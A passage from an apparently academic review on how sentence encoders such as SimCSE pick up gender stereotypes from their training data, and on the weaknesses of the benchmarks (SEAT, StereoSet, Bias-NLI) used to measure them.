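Unsupervised SimCSE forms each positive pair from one sentence with two dropout masks, so it does not fit that definition. In a set of a million different sentences, each is paired with itself with probability 1, while a random draw picks it with probability one in a million. Its PMI with itself is therefore log 1,000,000, or 13.8. Its PMI with every other sentence is minus infinity, because they never form a pair. At this optimum, "The nurse was tired" is equally far from "The woman was tired" and "The man was tired", because the pairs contain no information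 about which should be closer.

No encoder can reach that optimum, because a cosine can't fall below −1 and three vectors can't all point in opposite directions. With a million sentences, some have to stay closer together than others. Which sentences stay close depends largely on which ones BERT already represented as similar and on how far one pass over the data moves BERT. Any bias beyond BERT's is therefore more likely to come from changes to existing associations than from new ones.

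In supervised SimCSE the partner is a different sentence, written by a crowd worker, so p(y|x) describes what workers tended to write. If they often turned "a nurse" into "a woman" in their entailed captions, the loss would pull the embeddings of those sentences together. Each photo caption has too few hypotheses to estimate p(y|x) by counting, so the encoder has to generalize across captions with similar words. This generalization could also let a tendency spread thinly over thousands of captions affect a test sentence that appears in none of them.

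Even with suitable pairs, embeddings may be unable to reproduce PMI exactly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that dot products can do so if the PMI values of different items lie in a narrow enough range, a condition it calls "somewhat strict". Cosine is more restrictive because every sentence has a cosine of 1 with itself, whereas the PMI of an item with itself usually depends on how rare the item is.

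Another experiment in the same paper does use unsupervised SimCSE, on a harmless kind of association. The researchers put 20 colour words into three short sentences each, such as "This color is red", and averaged the embeddings for each colour. They arranged the colours in three dimensions so that the distances matched those between the embeddings. The layout roughly resembled both a standard map of how people perceive colours and a layout computed from how often colours appear near each other in photos. RoBERTa without SimCSE's training gave a similar layout, so the encoder had kept an association that the language model already had. Stereotypes could survive contrastive training in the same way.

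### More weight on informative words

So far the argument has treated each sentence as a single item. Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, studied how much each word contributes to the embedding. They measured a word's informativeness by its information gain,

KL(w) = Σᵥ P(v|w) log( P(v|w) / P(v) ),

where P(v) is the frequency of word v in the corpus and P(v|w) its frequency in sentences that contain w. This is the average PMI between w and the words that appear with it. It is close to zero for "the", which appears in sentences on every subject, and high for "NLP", which appears mostly in sentences on one subject.

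They also proved a connection to contrastive learning for a simplified encoder, in which a sentence embedding is the plain average of its word vectors. All sentences have the same length, the positive partner of a sentence is the sentence itself, and the negatives are random sentences. The similarity score is the dot product, without scaling vectors to length 1. The dot product of two sentences is then the average dot product over all pairs of their words. Using this, Kurita and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on the training objective and showed that it has the same optimum as skip-gram, a method for training word vectors. An earlier result on skip-gram then gives

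½‖w‖² ≈ KL(w),

so informative words have longer vectors and contribute more to the average.

The proof also implies that dropout pairs could carry word associations, including stereotypes, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In this simplified encoder, pulling a sentence towards itself raises the dot products between the words inside it. "Nurse" and "she" would move closer together if they often share a sentence, even though no training pair joins two different sentences. The effect is probably weaker in SimCSE itself, because with cosine similarity, pulling the two copies of a sentence together can only reduce the differences caused by dropout noise, and because the sentences are not new to BERT.

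The theorem covers neither cosine similarity nor the way BERT adjusts each word's vector to its context, so the measurements on real encoders are more important. Kurita and colleagues took 3,000 sentences from the STS-B development set and estimated how much each word contributed to the embedding. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, gradually turns a blank sentence into the real one and adds up each word's effect on the output along the way. Their other method, SHAP, hides different combinations of words and measures how the output changes. They then linearly regressed the contributions on information gain. R² is the percentage of the variation in contributions that information gain accounts for, and the slope is how steeply contributions rise with it.

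| Encoder | R², Integrated Gradients | Slope × 100, Integrated Gradients | R², SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, opening marker | 0.0% | 0.2 | 0.0% |
| Unsupervised SimCSE | 32.4% | 17.3 | 1.2% |
| Supervised SimCSE | 30.8% | 16.9 | 19.1% |
| BERT, averaged vectors | 24.4% | 7.9 | 0.5% |
| Sentence-BERT | 22.9% | 16.1 | 10.7% |

Much of the rise from 0.0% to 32.4% may reflect the choice of starting point, since BERT's averaged vectors already reach 24.4% without any contrastive training. The increase for unsupervised SimCSE also nearly disappears with SHAP, a method that earlier researchers have often called unreliable. Supervised SimCSE shows a clear increase under both methods. Sentence-BERT shows no gain in R² with Integrated Gradients, but the slope doubles, so informative words gain weight over uninformative ones.

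Giving nouns more weight in a sentence embedding could magnify a stereotype without changing any association between words. Suppose an embedding is the weighted sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the shared words "The person is a" and one for the final noun. The vector for "nurse" has a dot product of 0.3 with "woman" and 0.1 with "man". If the shared part has weight 2 and the noun weight 1, the nurse sentence has a cosine of (4 + 0.3)/5 = 0.86 with the woman sentence and (4 + 0.1)/5 = 0.82 with the man sentence. With the weights reversed, the cosines are (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.44 and (1 + 4 × 0.1)/5 = 0.28, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.16.

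Kurita and colleagues did not test this inference. They mention social bias only in their ethics statement, where they suggest that biases in the training data can affect sentence encoders. The effect may be weaker for words that name a gender than for job titles, because "man" and "woman" are common words, and common words tend to have low information gain. In the example sentences that Kurita and colleagues discuss, the nouns that gained weight were "guitar", "hat", "child" and "horse".

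### Tracing word associations to a corpus

To test the corpus explanation directly, researchers need to compare a model's bias with the text it learned from. They have done this most thoroughly for word embeddings such as GloVe, which take little compute to retrain. Word embeddings are also closely related to contrastive models mathematically. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) notes that skip-gram, another word-embedding method, approximates pointwise mutual information (PMI), the same quantity that contrastive image-text models encode. GloVe fits the dot product of two words' vectors to the logarithm of how often the words occur together, with extra terms that can absorb each word's overall frequency.

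Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News. They placed occupations along the direction that separates "she" from "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at the female extreme, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male one. They didn't calculate how much of this pattern word counts explain, and they warned that simple counts can mislead. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse" because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume, so a model that relied only on those phrases would link nursing to men. Word2vec avoids this error because it also captures indirect, or second-order, associations, in which words that appear in similar contexts end up close even if they rarely appear together.

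*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) compared word embeddings with the labour market, using existing GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For each of 50 occupations, the researchers computed how much closer its vector was to female words such as "she" and "sister" than to male ones. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. A word2vec model trained on Google News gave similar scores (correlation 0.88 with the GloVe scores), so the pattern was not specific to one algorithm or corpus.

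That 81% measures agreement with employment figures, which can differ from what the text says. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) suggests that embeddings are closer to people's stereotypes than to employment figures. The researchers predicted the gender bias of occupation words from the share of women in each job together with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically female or male the job was. The ratings remained a significant predictor (p < 0.00001), but the employment share did not (p > 0.2). So it would be wrong to defend these associations as simply a record of who does which job.

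Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, provided causal evidence by removing documents and retraining GloVe. They used Simple English Wikipedia and 20 years of *New York Times* articles. They mainly measured bias by how much more strongly science words were associated with male words, and arts words with female words. This bias was 0.96 standard deviations for Wikipedia and 1.14 for the newspaper.

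Retraining once for every document would have taken far too long, so they devised an approximation to predict how removing any document would change the bias. They then checked it by removing sets of documents and retraining. Predicted and actual bias agreed closely, with an r² of at least 0.985 in every setting. Removing random sets changed the bias significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 when they chose documents for their predicted influence. Removing 0.07% of the newspaper articles, selected this way, reversed the direction of the bias.

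Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to GloVe's bias, less than 1% of the corpus, also reduced bias in word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11 on the same measure, with no significant loss of accuracy on word analogies. Many of these articles described the work of male scientists and engineers, and some were obituaries.

The figure of 0.985 measures how well the method predicts the effect of an edit. Another comparison better estimates how much of the bias comes from words appearing together. Brunet and colleagues ran the bias test on 2,000 random sets of words, once with GloVe vectors and once with a table of the corpus's PMI values, with negative values replaced by zero. The two sets of results had an r² of 0.725, so PMI accounted for nearly three quarters of the variation in GloVe's bias.

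Indirect associations probably explain part of the rest. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms of them. On the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten documents that scored worst by PMI reduced the bias by 4%, whereas removing the ten that the full method identified reduced it by 40%.

The size of these effects is partly due to the test. Its score is an average over a few words, and the vectors of rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers" shift easily when a handful of articles are removed. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) also proved that this type of test systematically overestimates bias. Using their own measure, they found that skip-gram does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in the corpus, but that it does amplify the association for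 words with a gender stereotype. So even in these simple models, training can add to the bias in the text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* predicts that larger models will amplify bias less and reproduce the bias in their data more accurately, but that would not remove the bias that comes from the data.

All of these experiments keep the type of objective fixed and vary or measure the text. They are strong evidence that the corpus matters to a model that learns from which words appear together, but they can't show whether a model with a different objective would have learned less bias from the same text.

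### Tracing bias in a contrastive model of images and text

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis for CLIP in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together with a contrastive loss to match each image with its caption. Unlike unsupervised SimCSE, CLIP learns from pairs of different items, so the pairs themselves contain any association between a word and a gender in the captioned images.

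LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web that has been used to train several CLIP models. It came without information about the people in the images, so Girrbach and colleagues used software to find people and classifiers to label the perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity of about 200 million of them. On a sample that two people checked, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear".

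They then compared two numbers for each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". They measured bias in the data as the share of images captioned with that word that showed women, excluding images that showed both men and women or nobody whose gender was clear. They measured bias in the model as the word's average cosine with images of women minus its average cosine with images of men, divided by the standard deviation.

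For one CLIP model, the correlation was 0.84 (R² = 0.71) when the test images came from LAION-400M. With two other sets of images, R² was 0.57 and 0.64. Similar patterns held across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, R² was 0.64 and 0.63, although the training data came from a larger collection by the same organization.

The PMI formula predicts a relationship of this kind. The difference between a word's best scores with images of women and of men depends on the ratio of women to men in its images, relative to the ratio in the whole dataset. If the dataset is balanced and 80% of a word's images show women, the difference is the temperature times log 4, as for "nurse" in the toy corpus. The formula predicts a straight line against the logarithm of the ratio, whereas Girrbach and colleagues fitted one against the percentage of women. Between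 about 20% and 80% the two are nearly the same, and a curved fit improved R² by only one to three percentage points.

Girrbach and colleagues say the data predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias. The percentage refers to differences between categories, so R² would not change if CLIP associated every category too strongly with men by the same amount. The unexplained part could come from indirect associations, amplification during training or errors in the labels.

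The study is also correlational. Brunet and colleagues had edited GloVe's training data and retrained the model, but nobody did this with LAION-400M and CLIP. Images of nurses may differ from images of engineers in clothing and setting as well as gender, and CLIP could respond to those differences too. The results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who were not white. Even so, among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share showing people perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high as in the dataset overall.

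### The missing study of sentence encoders

None of these studies compares a sentence encoder's stereotypes with counts from its training text. Kurita and colleagues related word weights to corpus statistics but did not measure bias. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) tracks gender bias in occupation words as a language model trains and measures it in a sentence similarity task. But the model was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and its training was not contrastive.

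A study of SimCSE would be harder than one of GloVe because its associations come from two rounds of training. Researchers would have to remove documents from BERT's books and Wikipedia articles, then repeat the pretraining and the contrastive training. They could more easily calculate the PMI between job words and gender words in English Wikipedia and correlate it with the bias of BERT and of unsupervised SimCSE, measured on the same sentences. If the correlation were much higher for SimCSE, contrastive training would have made the associations in the text easier to detect by cosine. Researchers could then train a simple classifier on BERT's frozen embeddings to check whether the same associations were already there.

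## How stereotypes in sentence encoders are measured

Researchers need a bias score to compare an encoder's stereotypes with those in its training text or in another encoder. The main tests differ in the sentences they use and in how they turn a model's output into a score. An encoder can do well on some of these tests simply because it is bad at comparing sentences.

### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

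*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to whole sentences. The resulting Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts names and other words into templates with little meaning of their own, such as "This is a [word]" and "[word] is here".

One version tests whether men's names are more closely associated with careers, and women's names with family. Let A be a set of sentences with career words and B a set with family words. The association of a name sentence w is the difference between two average cosines:

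s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b), over all a in A and b in B.

If X contains the sentences with men's names and Y those with women's names, the effect size is

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together).

Suppose the two sentences with men's names have associations of 0.05 and 0.03, and the two with women's names have 0.01 and −0.01. The means differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.022, so d is 1.8. The highest possible value is 2, and an unbiased encoder would score 0. A permutation test then estimates how likely a difference this large is to arise by chance. It pools the name sentences, splits them into two equal groups in many other ways, and records how often the difference is larger than the original.

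On the test of names and careers, May and colleagues found an effect size of 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT. BERT's low score is weak evidence that it lacks bias, because it also scored only 0.62 on a harmless association, of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, where GloVe scored 1.56. May and colleagues represented each sentence by the vector of BERT's opening marker, which is a poor basis for comparing sentences. They warn that SEAT can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

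May and colleagues also found some erratic results. One test pairs mathematics with art and another pairs science with art, so the two should give similar results for gender. For averaged GloVe vectors, both tests had a p-value of 10⁻⁵. For BERT the p-values were 10⁻⁵ and 0.14, and for GPT, an early OpenAI language model, they were 0.89 and 10⁻⁴. They suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be unsuitable for these encoders.

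Later researchers have relied less on SEAT. Jacqueline He and colleagues dropped it as a main measure for MABEL, their debiased encoder, partly because models debiased with other methods had scored well on SEAT without becoming fairer on other tests. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) called SEAT ineffective for BERT because four of six tests on a debiased BERT showed no significant bias. This is weak evidence against SEAT, since successful debiasing would produce the same result.

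The effect size, d, is also a poor measure of what contrastive training changes. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so d stays the same if every difference in cosine becomes ten times larger. SimCSE spreads out BERT's crowded embeddings, which could widen the gap between "woman" and "man" without changing d. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) addresses the crowding by whitening the embeddings before the test, so that they spread evenly in all directions. Researchers have also extended SEAT to newer models. For example, *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) applies it to the final layer of large language models.

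### StereoSet and the iCAT score

For StereoSet, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked crowd workers in the United States to write items about gender, professions, race and religion. Each item has a context and three options. In half of the items, the options fill a blank in the context. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", they are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In the other half, the options are whole sentences that might follow the context. Five more workers classified the options for each item, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 16,995 items (83%) on which at least three agreed.

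The language model score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which a model prefers a related option to the unrelated one, and should be 100. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items on which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, and should be 50. Nadeem and colleagues combined the two into the idealized context association test score, or iCAT:

iCAT = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50.

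Luo and Glass also report the second factor separately, as a percentage called the fairness score. On the fill-in-the-blank items, unsupervised SimCSE built on BERT had a language model score of 89.46 and a fairness score of 83.38, so its iCAT is 89.46 × 0.8338 = 74.59. Halving the fairness score gives 41.69, so the stereotype score was either 41.69 or 58.31. Both produce the same fairness score, so readers can't tell from it whether the model chose stereotypes or anti-stereotypes more often.

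The combined score, iCAT, can't distinguish a model that chooses at random from one that is strongly biased. A random model has a stereotype score of about 50, and thus a nearly perfect fairness score of 100, but its language model score is also only 50, which lowers its iCAT to 50. A model that always identifies the related options and picks the stereotype three times out of four also gets an iCAT of 50.

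Pretrained RoBERTa is a real example of a model that looks fair for the wrong reason. Its fairness score was 96.78, but it preferred a related option only 32.18% of the time, which is worse than guessing. (Luo and Glass list its iCAT as 16.14, although their formula gives 31.14.)

iCAT can also rise while bias gets worse. Between BERT and unsupervised SimCSE, the fairness score fell from 89.90 to 83.38, but the language model score rose from 78.52 to 89.46. The gain outweighed the loss, and iCAT rose from 70.58 to 74.59. Anyone interested in bias should therefore look at the two components separately.

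The stereotype score also does not reflect the size of a preference. Cosines of 0.621 and 0.620 count as much as cosines of 0.9 and 0.2, so a model with many tiny preferences for stereotypes can score worse than a model with a few large ones.

Discrete scoring, which uses only an entailment classifier's labels, adds the problem of ties. Luo and Glass count a preference for the stereotype when its label is closer to entailment than the anti-stereotype's label, but their paper gives no rule for two options with the same label. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are ties, and that the stereotype wins 15 of the others and the anti-stereotype 5. The results depend heavily on how one treats the ties:

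| Treatment of the 80 ties | Stereotype score | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| Count none as a preference for the stereotype | 15 | 30 |
| Count half as a preference for the stereotype | 55 | 90 |
| Leave them out | 75 | 50 |

### Faulty items

Some StereoSet items don't measure stereotypes. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) lists 22 kinds of flaws in StereoSet and a similar benchmark, CrowS-Pairs. Luo and Glass cite that paper when they acknowledge that StereoSet "is not perfect".

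Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, used the list to repair the gender items in both benchmarks. One StereoSet item offers "caring" and "hate" to complete "My mother is the most ___ person i know". Only "caring" is grammatical, so a competent model will choose it, and StereoSet counts that choice as a stereotype. Another item, about whether a "young" or "old" grandfather spoiled his grandchildren, concerns age more than gender. Items like the first could make a model look more biased just because it understands language better. This matters for comparing BERT with SimCSE, because SimCSE has a better language model score than BERT but a lower fairness score.

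Luo and Glass's adaptation of StereoSet may introduce another error. A sentence encoder can't fill in a blank, so they replaced the blank with "what" and compared "Girls tend to be more what than boys" with each completed sentence. The completions "soft" and "determined" differ in frequency, tone and meaning, and any of these differences could affect the cosine. SimCSE gives more weight to informative words, so the result could partly depend on which adjective changes the embedding more.

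Zakizadeh and Pilehvar avoid this problem by varying only the gender words between the options. For example, one original item offered "nurturing" and "masculine" to complete "Her mother was very ___". They replaced it with a sentence about someone very nurturing, in which the choice is between "mother" and "father". After they edited some items and removed others, 223 of StereoSet's 252 gender items and 187 of CrowS-Pairs' 210 remained.

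They then scored BERT, RoBERTa, the related model ALBERT and several debiased versions on both benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured the same thing, they should rank the models similarly. The rank correlation was 0.325 with the original items, which was not statistically significant, and 0.447 with the repaired ones. StereoSet's gender items mostly concern personality traits, while those in CrowS-Pairs mostly concern behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. Balancing the types of stereotype raised the correlation to 0.667. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the choice of items, although two benchmarks can agree and both be wrong.

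Researchers still use StereoSet. *StereoDetect* (2025) reworks its public items because of their "many pitfalls", and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) calls the benchmark "foundational" and builds on it.

### Gendered nouns, professions and emotions

Luo and Glass added tests with much simpler sentences. They took 71 pairs of gendered nouns, such as "uncle" and "aunt", from earlier work, along with 65 occupations and 40 words for emotions and emotional situations. A typical prompt is "The person is a [profession]" or "The person feels [emotion]", and the model has to link it to a masculine or a feminine noun. The gender bias score (gbs) is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the masculine noun. The ideal score is 50.

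A random model would score 50 too, so they also tested whether a model recognises the gender of the nouns themselves. The percentage it gets right is the gender recognition score (grs), which should be 100. The two scores are combined like those for StereoSet:

iCAT = grs × min(gbs, 100 − gbs) / 50.

Suppose a model links "nurse" to the masculine noun in 11 of the 71 pairs. Its gender bias score is 15.5, which gives a fairness score of 31. If it correctly identifies the gender of 97% of the nouns, its iCAT for "nurse" is 30. A model that guesses on both tests gets 50, so here too a guessing model can score higher than one that identifies gender accurately but is biased.

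The recognition test shows whether a model can interpret gendered nouns, but not whether it can interpret job titles. A model could recognise every aunt as a woman, give random answers about nurses, and still get a perfect combined score.

Averages can hide opposite biases. If a model links every nurse to women and every engineer to men, its average gender bias score for the two jobs is 50. Luo and Glass therefore also compared two of their models on individual professions and emotions. They acknowledge that some of the nouns, such as "poetess" and "manageress", are rare.

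### Bias-NLI

Bias-NLI, the inference test by Dev and colleagues, defines fairness as predicting the correct label, whereas the tests above compare two options. The correct label is neutral for every sentence pair, such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", because the first sentence neither implies nor rules out the second.

A program generated the pairs from the template "The [subject] [verb] a/an [object]". It combined 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of gendered words, such as "gentleman" and "lady", to make over two million sentence pairs. Dev and colleagues left out occupations that already specify a gender, such as "nun" and "salesman". They also built 2.1 million pairs about nationality and 1.1 million about religion. The nationality pairs test, for example, whether a model treats a sentence about an "evil person" as implying the same sentence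 about a French person.

Three measures summarise the results, and each should equal 1:

- Net neutral is the average probability that the model gives to the neutral label.
- Fraction neutral is the share of pairs for which neutral is the most likely label.
- The threshold measure is the share of pairs for which the probability of neutral exceeds a chosen value, either 0.5 or 0.7.

For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.30 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.30 for contradiction, the pair counts as neutral in the fraction, but it adds only 0.40 to the net neutral average and fails both thresholds.

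Bias-NLI penalises random guessing, because a model that picks one of the three labels at random is right only a third of the time. The pairwise tests have no such protection unless they include a separate measure of understanding:

| Measure | Perfect score | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT effect size | 0 | 0 |
| StereoSet stereotype score | 50 | 50 |
| StereoSet language model score | 100 | 50 |
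| Gender recognition score | 100 | 50 |
| Bias-NLI fraction neutral | 1 | 0.33 |

A model that labels everything neutral gets a perfect score on Bias-NLI, even though it would also treat "matriarch" and "woman" as unrelated. Ordinary inference errors can lower the score without any bias. For example, a classifier might label the accountant sentence as entailing both the man sentence and the woman sentence because the verb and object match. Its fraction neutral would be 0, although it treats men and women alike. Dev and colleagues recognise that such errors can produce invalid inferences. Comparing the results for "man" and "woman" would help separate bias from ordinary errors.

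A sentence encoder can't be tested on Bias-NLI directly, because it produces vectors rather than labels. He and colleagues first trained each encoder on SNLI as an inference model and then tested it on Bias-NLI, so their scores reflect that training as well as the original encoder.

### Variation between identical training runs

A score is hard to interpret if retraining the same model changes it. For *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary language tasks. The smaller models' accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews, for example, was 91.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

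SEAT results varied much more. On some tests, the effect size was positive for one copy and negative for another, and statistical significance also varied. Even for a single copy, the result often depended on whether the researchers used the sentence's vector or the vectors of the tested words.

StereoSet was steadier overall, but less so for small categories and individual items. Aribandi and colleagues found these stereotype scores for the smaller BERT models:

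| Items | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 57.1 ± 2.8 |
| Gender | 59.1 ± 0.7 | 58.2 ± 2.5 |
| Race | 54.8 ± 1.1 | 54.4 ± 4.7 |
| Religion | 51.8 ± 2.8 | 68.9 ± 8.0 |

The same models look nearly neutral on religion in one benchmark and strongly biased in the other. The copies split three to two between the two options on many items.

A standard deviation of 0.7 in the overall StereoSet stereotype score equals 1.4 on the fairness scale, so the drop of 6.5 points from BERT to unsupervised SimCSE is probably too large to be noise from the random seed. This is a rough estimate, because Aribandi and colleagues scored BERT by its own predictions and did not retrain SimCSE or measure cosines.

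### From test scores to unfair applications

A stable and well-designed test may still fail to predict harm. Researchers call a measure intrinsic if it is taken on the model itself and extrinsic if it is taken on an application built on the model. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two kinds of measure correlate for word embeddings.

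They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, then made them more or less biased by changing the training text or adjusting the trained vectors. They measured each version's bias with WEAT and used that version to build an application, which either identified whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish. They measured an application's bias as the difference in its accuracy between groups, such as more errors when "she" refers to a farmer.

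Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores had no consistent relationship with bias in applications. Bias in the pronoun task correlated moderately and positively with WEAT for word2vec, but not significantly for fastText. In most conditions the correlation was absent or negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to measure bias in the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024) replied in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that many of these comparisons mixed different biases. For example, a WEAT test about mathematics and the arts need not predict errors about doctors and secretaries. They repeated the experiment with WEAT word lists taken from each application's own test data. Correlations were moderate to high for some applications but close to zero for others. Mismatched tests therefore explain part of the original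 result, but WEAT was still not a reliable predictor after the tests were matched.

The problem also affects research on large language models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes conflicting findings to inconsistent metrics, and it uses the same method to measure occupational gender bias before and after a model is adapted to a task. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that intrinsic measures are not enough to predict how bias will appear in a model's output.

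These findings may apply less strongly to sentence encoders used for search. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiments, a trained network made the decision from the embeddings, and it could discard or alter the associations. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine uses the same quantity that SEAT measures, so a biased cosine can directly change the ranking. The test sentences still need to resemble the documents the system will rank. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, therefore applies the same cosine comparison to real biographies instead of templates.

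## The direct comparison of SimCSE with entailment classifiers

Luo and Glass ran StereoSet and their gendered-noun tests on seven models that they class as similarity-based and on three entailment classifiers. The classifier was fairer than supervised SimCSE on every test when both started from the same pretrained model. That result is solid, but the two kinds of model differ in several ways. Much of the classifiers' lead over the other models also depends on the scoring method.

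### Models and scoring

The similarity-based group includes pretrained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Luo and Glass say they scored these three models by next sentence prediction (NSP). The group also includes unsupervised and supervised SimCSE, each in BERT and RoBERTa versions. There is no SimCSE model built on DeBERTa.

The entailment classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on MultiNLI (MNLI). Each training example combined a premise p and a hypothesis h into a single statement of the form "h is entailed by p", which the model learned to classify as true, neutral or false.

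This format lets a classifier attempt other tasks without further training. To judge whether a film review is positive, it decides whether the review entails that the film is good. Luo and Glass used four such tasks to check that their classifiers weren't fair simply because they understood little. Average accuracy was 79.8% for the RoBERTa classifier and 82.9% for the DeBERTa classifier. FLAN, a language model about 400 times larger, reached 79.6% with a handful of training examples. Luo and Glass don't report an average for the BERT classifier.

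Luo and Glass scored each classifier twice, once by its probabilities (continuous scoring) and once by only its predicted labels (discrete scoring). SimCSE doesn't predict labels, so they ranked its options by the inner product of the embeddings, which equals the cosine similarity when both vectors have length 1.

### The fairness scores

In this table, 100 means no preference for the stereotype or for either gender. The last column gives the percentage of nouns such as "aunt" whose gender the model identified.

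| Model | StereoSet, within sentence | StereoSet, between sentences | Professions | Emotions | Gender recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.9 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 64.1 |
| BERT, unsupervised SimCSE | 83.4 | 81.4 | 68.8 | 69.0 | 85.9 |
| BERT, supervised SimCSE | 74.8 | 80.7 | 30.5 | 40.5 | 97.2 |
| BERT classifier, continuous | 87.5 | 97.0 | 68.6 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| BERT classifier, discrete | 95.8 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 75.0 |
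| RoBERTa | 96.8 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, unsupervised SimCSE | 82.7 | 81.9 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa, supervised SimCSE | 75.3 | 80.3 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 99.3 |
| RoBERTa classifier, continuous | 78.5 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 99.3 |
| RoBERTa classifier, discrete | 92.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 88.7 |
| DeBERTa | 99.7 | 94.2 | 73.5 | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| DeBERTa classifier, continuous | 89.2 | 91.0 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 100.0 |
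| DeBERTa classifier, discrete | 95.7 | 94.0 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 97.5 |

The differences are largest for professions. Supervised SimCSE built on BERT has a fairness score of 30.5, which corresponds to choosing one gender's noun about 85% of the time. Unsupervised SimCSE scores 68.8 and the BERT classifier with continuous scoring scores 68.6, both corresponding to a split of about 66 to 34. With discrete scoring, the same classifier comes within a point of an even split.

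Supervised SimCSE is less fair than unsupervised SimCSE in seven of the eight comparisons, although the two differences on StereoSet's between-sentence items are too small to mean much. The exception is RoBERTa on emotions, where the supervised version scores 76.7 and the unsupervised version 67.5.

That exception is doubtful. Luo and Glass report a standard deviation of 4.6 for the supervised RoBERTa model on emotions but don't say what it measures. They also report that the model's iCAT score for "sad" is below 40, which means a fairness score of about 40 or less. If 4.6 were the standard deviation across the 40 emotion words, no word could have a fairness score below about 48. Either the deviation measures something else or one of the figures is wrong.

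They also compared this model with the continuous RoBERTa classifier word by word. The classifier's iCAT score was more than 20 points higher for most professions and almost 50 points higher for "dental hygienist". It did worse only on "bartender". For emotions, the classifier did better on 35 of the 40 words. The exceptions were "scared", "terrified", "depressed", "devastated" and "miserable". The classifier's score for "sad" was also below 40. Gordon lists "anxious", "depressed" and "devastated" among the emotions that biased language models treat as feminine. Inference training therefore did not remove some of the strongest associations between gender and distress.

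### Luo and Glass's explanation

Luo and Glass summarize their view as "Similarity causes bias, logic leads to fairness." They argue that entailment training removes much of a model's knowledge of which words go together, along with many stereotypes.

They support this with plots made using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, keeping neighbours close where possible. The plots show how RoBERTa-based SimCSE and the RoBERTa classifier represent gendered nouns, professions and emotions. In the SimCSE plots, a straight line separates masculine from feminine nouns with high accuracy, and related professions form clusters, with "carpenter" next to "plumber", for example, and "lawyer" next to "judge". The classifier's points look more random.

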